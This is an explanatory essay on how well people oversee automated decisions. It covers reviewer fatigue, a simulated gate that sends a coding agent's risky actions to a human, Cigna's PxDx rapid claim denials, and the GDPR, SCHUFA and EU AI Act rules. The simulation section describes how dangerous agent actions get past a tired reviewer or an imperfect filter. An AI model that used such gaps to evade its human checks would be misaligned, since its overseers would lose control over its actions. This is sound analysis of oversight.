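Many of these measures take reviewing time, which lengthens waits most when the queue is busy. If a question on the screen adds 20 seconds to each 90-second review, the average wait at 30 requests an hour rises from 4.5 minutes to about 20. The company then has to send fewer requests or hire more reviewers. Otherwise, people will learn to click through the question.

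The paper considers the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, often as part of a long plan. It adds that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. These points are a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder than using a search engine, but they don't establish how large the lasting effects are.

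Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a person needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and that no interface can fix a working day that is too long. Critics may also say that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that laws require oversight now. They add that developers often train AI systems on human ratings, so poor judgement by the raters would weaken the method that is supposed to make oversight unnecessary.

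### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant as part of their ordinary work. The 159 students on the tutors' statistics course discussed exercises with the assistant, in 2,493 interactions. The tutors read logs of the conversations afterwards and wrote feedback on at least five a week, so they could choose what to read and no student was waiting for them.

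The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom in how they worked. They still found the work repetitive and "like a chore", and wanted to know whether their feedback made any difference. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

For most of the course, the tutors were right to doubt that their work mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before it changed the assistant, so the researchers used it only once, in week 9, to revise the assistant's instructions. At the same time, they updated the tutors' software so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The tutors liked filtering and sharing most, but still weren't sure that their work mattered.

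The tutors also had no agreed standard. One realized they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that software can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. Without that decision, nobody can count hits and false alarms.

Eight tutors on one course can't represent overseers in general, and they used the new software for only about three weeks. The study also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. But it does show that overseers can become discouraged even with a light workload, so reducing the number of requests may not be enough to keep them engaged.

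*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a trial in British classrooms, where human tutors supervised an AI tutor and approved the vast majority of its messages. Three of the tutors said the work had helped them develop professionally. Some of the statistics tutors also valued what they learned from reading the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a risk that people who learn a subject from an AI may come to judge its answers by its own standards.

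### Attention as a budget

Sending more cases to a reviewer could make a system less safe if each review uses up some of that person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two versions of the software that decides which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. One sends the reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. With the second, the reviewer sees more of what the agent does, but by the three-hundredth harmless request may be approving everything, including any dangerous action that follows.

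Turan tested the idea in a simulation with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who caught every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by 2 percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer had a 60% chance at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

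| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest setting sent an intermediate number of the 125 actions for review. If the software sent too few, dangerous ones ran without review. If it sent all of them, a reviewer with C = 25 would judge almost half with only a 20% chance of catching each dangerous one.

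Turan simulated the reviewer instead of studying real ones, assumed the fatigue curve, and says that the result follows from it. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, gets worse quickly, and never recovers with a break. Research on an earlier system, FALCON, had already modelled reviewers who tire, and Turan applies the idea to coding agents.

Whether an extra request does harm depends on how much it actually lowers the reviewer's hit rate on later actions. Suppose a reviewer has 50 actions left to judge, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the software adds a routine one with a 0.1% chance. Reviewing the extra action can catch at most 0.001 dangerous actions on average. If it also lowers the hit rate on the other 50 by 2 percentage points, as in the simulation, the reviewer will miss an average of 50 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.01 more dangerous actions, ten times the most that the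 extra review could catch. Sending the extra action would be worthwhile if it lowered the hit rate by less than 0.2 points.

There are few real estimates of the drop. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is a fall of roughly 0.24 percentage points per prompt at most, and some of it may reflect differences between the testers. The Swedish nurses' ratings showed no clear change after about 26 calls. If the true figure is near 0.2, whether to send everything or send less depends on how dangerous the extra requests are.

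Sending the reviewer fewer cases also means relying on the software to choose them. Even at its safest settings, the simulated system let through 22% to 56% of the dangerous actions. Turan attributes this partly to a deliberately difficult set of actions. Some of the dangerous actions got past a tired reviewer, but the software allowed others to run without showing them to anyone, so a more alert reviewer would not have caught those.

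## Claim denials in seconds and the laws that require human review

In Turan's simulation, even a tired reviewer looks at every action the software sends. Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected claims too quickly to look at each one, according to an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes a system named PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

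### How PxDx denied claims

Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software compares each claim with the list. If the diagnosis code matches, Cigna can pay automatically. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The software only looks up pairs on a list, so this doesn't require AI.

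A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A person reading at ordinary speed gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, or roughly 3,000 per working day.

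One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer finally read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna then paid.

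Former Cigna executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company often found it cheaper to pay small bills. PxDx cut the cost of a denial to almost nothing, so Cigna could refuse those bills too. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, and it went on to add the test. Cigna also expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

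Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. The company also said patients have already had the test or treatment by the time PxDx checks the claim, so a denial affects who pays, not whether they get care. Becker's, a trade publication for insurers, quotes a spokesperson who said PxDx leaves medical directors more time for complex reviews.

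In court, Cigna has disputed the 1.2-second figure. According to its part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna hasn't published a figure of its own. Even if the average were 12 seconds, the busiest doctor would have needed about ten hours per working day for PxDx claims alone.

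Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong. A list written by doctors could be right about most claims, and van Terheyden's case shows only that the list was sometimes wrong. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the work on PxDx, said it was meant to catch unnecessary or even harmful care.

### The lawsuit over the doctor's signature

Cigna members sued the insurer in a California federal court in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its medical directors used the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in March 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he found the plan's wording doesn't let Cigna leave the decision to an algorithm and have a medical director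 merely push "the button".

The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so he assumed that the members' account was true. He let them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to payment. Cigna can therefore be liable for how it decided their claims even if the members can't show that it owed them the money.

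By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members, apparently in the California case, asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable proposed in August, the two sides would argue over that request until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

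### Presence, authority and examination

A law on human review can require a person to be present, signing or clicking before a decision takes effect. It can require that person to have authority, including the training and the means to change the decision. Or it can require them to examine the facts of the case and form a judgement. PxDx clearly had a person present. The medical directors probably had authority too, since they were doctors and could have refused to sign. According to the former employees, the directors did not examine the cases.

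Even before Senate Bill 1120, California allowed only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical question, to deny care as medically unnecessary. The members suing Cigna rely on that older rule. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), adds that software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires whoever makes the decision to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's relevant medical history and individual circumstances.

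The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by using a simple list instead of AI. It also covers reviews done after treatment, such as PxDx reviews. Software may still approve claims by itself. This makes sense because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a patient with a bill or without care, as a mistaken denial does.

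Even as Cigna describes it, PxDx might not meet this standard. The information Cigna lists comes from the claim and the coverage policy, and does not include the patient's medical history. Van Terheyden's case shows how that history can be relevant when a code fails to match, although Cigna could argue that it isn't.

The law sets no minimum time per case and doesn't specify how a regulator should check that a doctor considered the facts. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) requires insurers to open their tools to inspection and periodically review the tools' performance, but it doesn't set a minimum time or a way to check the doctors' reviews either. State insurance law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover many American workers.

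### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

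If "solely" is read literally, a person only has to be present, because a decision that somebody signs isn't solely automated. European data protection authorities closed part of this loophole with guidelines in 2018. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This brings the rule closer to requiring that the person examine the decision, though guidelines don't bind a court.

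In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice addressed a related loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had agreed, SCHUFA's score would not have counted as a decision, and the bank could have said that an employee was involved in its own decision.

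The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. An automated step that largely determines the result therefore still falls under Article 22, even if a person acts at the end of the process.

The judgment doesn't define "strongly". A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions doesn't prove that the decisions rely strongly on the scores, because the scores may be accurate. Better evidence would be whether decisions still follow a score that is clearly wrong, for example because it includes someone else's debts.

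The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

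The same Act lets organizations make many more decisions without human involvement. For decisions that don't rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records, they generally only have to tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A British lender therefore has less reason than a European one to pretend that an employee made the decision. But human intervention after a decision helps only people who ask for it, and Cigna expected 95% of its members not to appeal.

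### Article 14 of the EU AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires developers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Developers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it.

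The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column applies them to a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Knows that the software handles career breaks badly, and notices if the rankings suddenly change |
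| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that a low rank can make a good application look worse |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 70 isn't a 70% chance of success in the job |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviews an applicant whom the software ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switches off the ranking and reads the applications by hand |

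Clause (a) requires the ability to detect malfunctions but sets no minimum share that an overseer must detect. An overseer who notices half of the malfunctions and one who notices nearly all could both count as able to monitor the system.

Clause (b) is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. It requires awareness, so a developer could formally comply by adding a warning to the manual. But awareness may not be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned less accurately when a model gave them bad advice.

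Clause (d) gives the overseer authority over a particular decision, but the employer can weaken that authority by rewarding speed. Clause (e) suits machines that act continuously. One group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues organized asked what a "safe state" would mean for a system that matches people with jobs. If the recruiter stops the ranking, nobody is physically hurt, but applicants may wait for weeks, and those the software has already rejected don't get another chance.

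The fifth paragraph of Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the only part of the article that requires people to examine each case, rather than just to be able to do so.

If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and they make their mistakes independently, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But the same lookalikes will tend to fool both people, and the second may defer to the first if they know the first person's answer. Requiring them to check separately guards against this deference. However, EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are the settings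 where a false match can do the most harm.

### The deployer's duties and the postponed dates

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how many cases one person may review. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system may pose a risk, the deployer must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. Van Terheyden got his first denial in early 2022 and won his case in late June, so a somewhat longer dispute could outlast the logs if a company kept them only for the minimum period.

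In her seminar talk, Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that these duties cover only part of what people mean by human oversight, and that the Act contains few technical specifications. Most of the responsibility for choosing suitable measures falls on the developer. She also raised the exemption for AI that performs only a "preparatory task". A company might claim this exemption by describing a ranking of applicants as preparation for a recruiter's decision. But the Act treats a listed system as high-risk whenever it profiles people, which a system that ranks applicants would normally do.

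PxDx would probably fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, and its list of high-risk uses includes setting health insurance prices but not handling a private insurer's claims. California's broader wording suits a case like Cigna's better, because the harm there comes from the lack of examination and not from how sophisticated the software is.

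The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Regulators will presume that a developer who follows an officially recognized standard meets the matching requirements. Compliance would be easy to prove if the standard required a stop button and a training course. Requiring trials with real overseers would cost more but would show whether they catch errors.

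### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that better wording can fix such rules. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they restrict solely automated decisions, protect officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, or require meaningful human input. He argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people generally can't provide the oversight that the policies require.

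He then argues that the policies do harm beyond failing to catch errors. A government agency can make a questionable algorithm acceptable by promising critics that a person will check every decision, although the check may achieve little. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the person who was supposed to notice.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe is partly an example. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been neglecting her job, so some blame was fair, but investigators had also faulted Uber for how it supervised her.

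Green proposes institutional oversight in place of reliance on individual reviewers. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that any human oversight it plans will work, so the burden of proof would fall on the agency rather than on the people its decisions harm. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject the algorithm.

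California has a modest version of this for health plans. A plan must file its procedure for judging medical necessity with the state regulator for approval and disclose it to the public on request. But a written procedure can require a careful review that doctors have no time to carry out. Green's demand for evidence is stricter because it would require testing the reviewers as well as describing their job.

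Institutional review has weaknesses too. It takes place before deployment, but a system can get worse later, as the AI in the heart-sound experiment did. A legislature may approve a harmful system because the people it harms have few votes. Green wrote about governments, but an insurer's customers have no comparable chance to vote on its software.

### Can oversight be tested and improved?

Supporters of human oversight can reply that reviewers' performance varies widely and that employers can change some of the causes. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, and people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information. Poor results from one arrangement therefore don't show that every arrangement will fail.

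Langer and colleagues base their research agenda on this view. They want researchers to compare different designs for the same oversight job, first in simulations and test environments and then over long periods of real use. The studies would measure how well overseers understand the system and the task, how hard they have to work, how many faulty outputs they detect, how long they take to resolve a problem, and how the system performs with and without them. Langer and colleagues also plan a software toolkit for testing oversight, and they expect designers to need several rounds of testing and revision.

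Spatola found that tools that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that these people later missed even obvious errors. A test in the first week of use could therefore overstate how well people catch errors. He asks policymakers to require checks on whether officials still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and whether the job leaves them time to look.

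This agenda and Green's proposal both demand evidence that oversight works, but they differ on what should happen before that evidence exists. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas the AI Act allows a company to deploy a system if its developer has followed the required procedures. Green's rule seems better where a mistake is serious and hard to reverse, such as wrongly taking a child into care. For a system that sorts routine letters, waiting could do more harm than the errors would.

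The seminar's legal group noted that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. If studies found that reviewers catch 60% of wrongful denials, a regulator would still have to decide whether patients should bear the other 40%.

### What a regulator could ask to see

The time spent on each case is the simplest evidence to collect. It is most useful at the extremes, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But an average doesn't show how the time was distributed. A doctor who spends two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the other 99 also averages 1.2 seconds. Long times can mislead too, since a claim may stay open on a screen while the doctor does something else. If a regulator set a minimum of one minute, some reviewers would open several claims at once and wait for the minute to pass.

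A log of which documents the reviewer opened is harder to explain away, because it can prove that nobody looked at the patient's file. A reviewer could still open the file without reading it, and the log would not show this.

Planted errors measure the hit rate directly. In a claims department, a planted error would be a claim that the list rejects although the patient's file justifies it, like van Terheyden's. Even a careful doctor couldn't catch it from the codes alone, so the test would expose a badly designed process as well as a careless doctor. The measured hit rate can be too high if the company chooses easy errors or warns its staff. The test also needs many planted errors, and correct denials for comparison.

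Override rates are as ambiguous for claim denials as they are for prescribing alerts, and a company can manipulate them. If a regulator treated a low rate as a violation, the company could tell its staff to overturn a few denials of inexpensive claims each day.

The success rate of appeals can mislead too, because it covers only the denials that people appealed. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee that questioned Cigna in 2023 noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for mostly older Americans) appealed about one in five denials of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. PxDx handled different claims, so its figures may differ. Suppose 5% of its denials were appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded. Then 4% of all denials would have proved wrong and 1% right, and nobody would have re-examined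 the other 95%, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

Workload figures can show that a proper review was impossible. If the busiest Cigna doctor had spent one minute on each claim, she would have needed about 50 hours per working day. A reasonable workload proves much less, because a reviewer with plenty of time may still not use it. Companies can make the workload look lighter by counting a batch of 50 claims as one review, or by listing reviewers who spend most of the week on other duties.

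A regulator can catch some of these tricks by checking the figures against each other. For example, if a company reports two minutes per claim and 3,000 claims per doctor per day, the figures can't both be right, because each doctor would have to work 100 hours a day.
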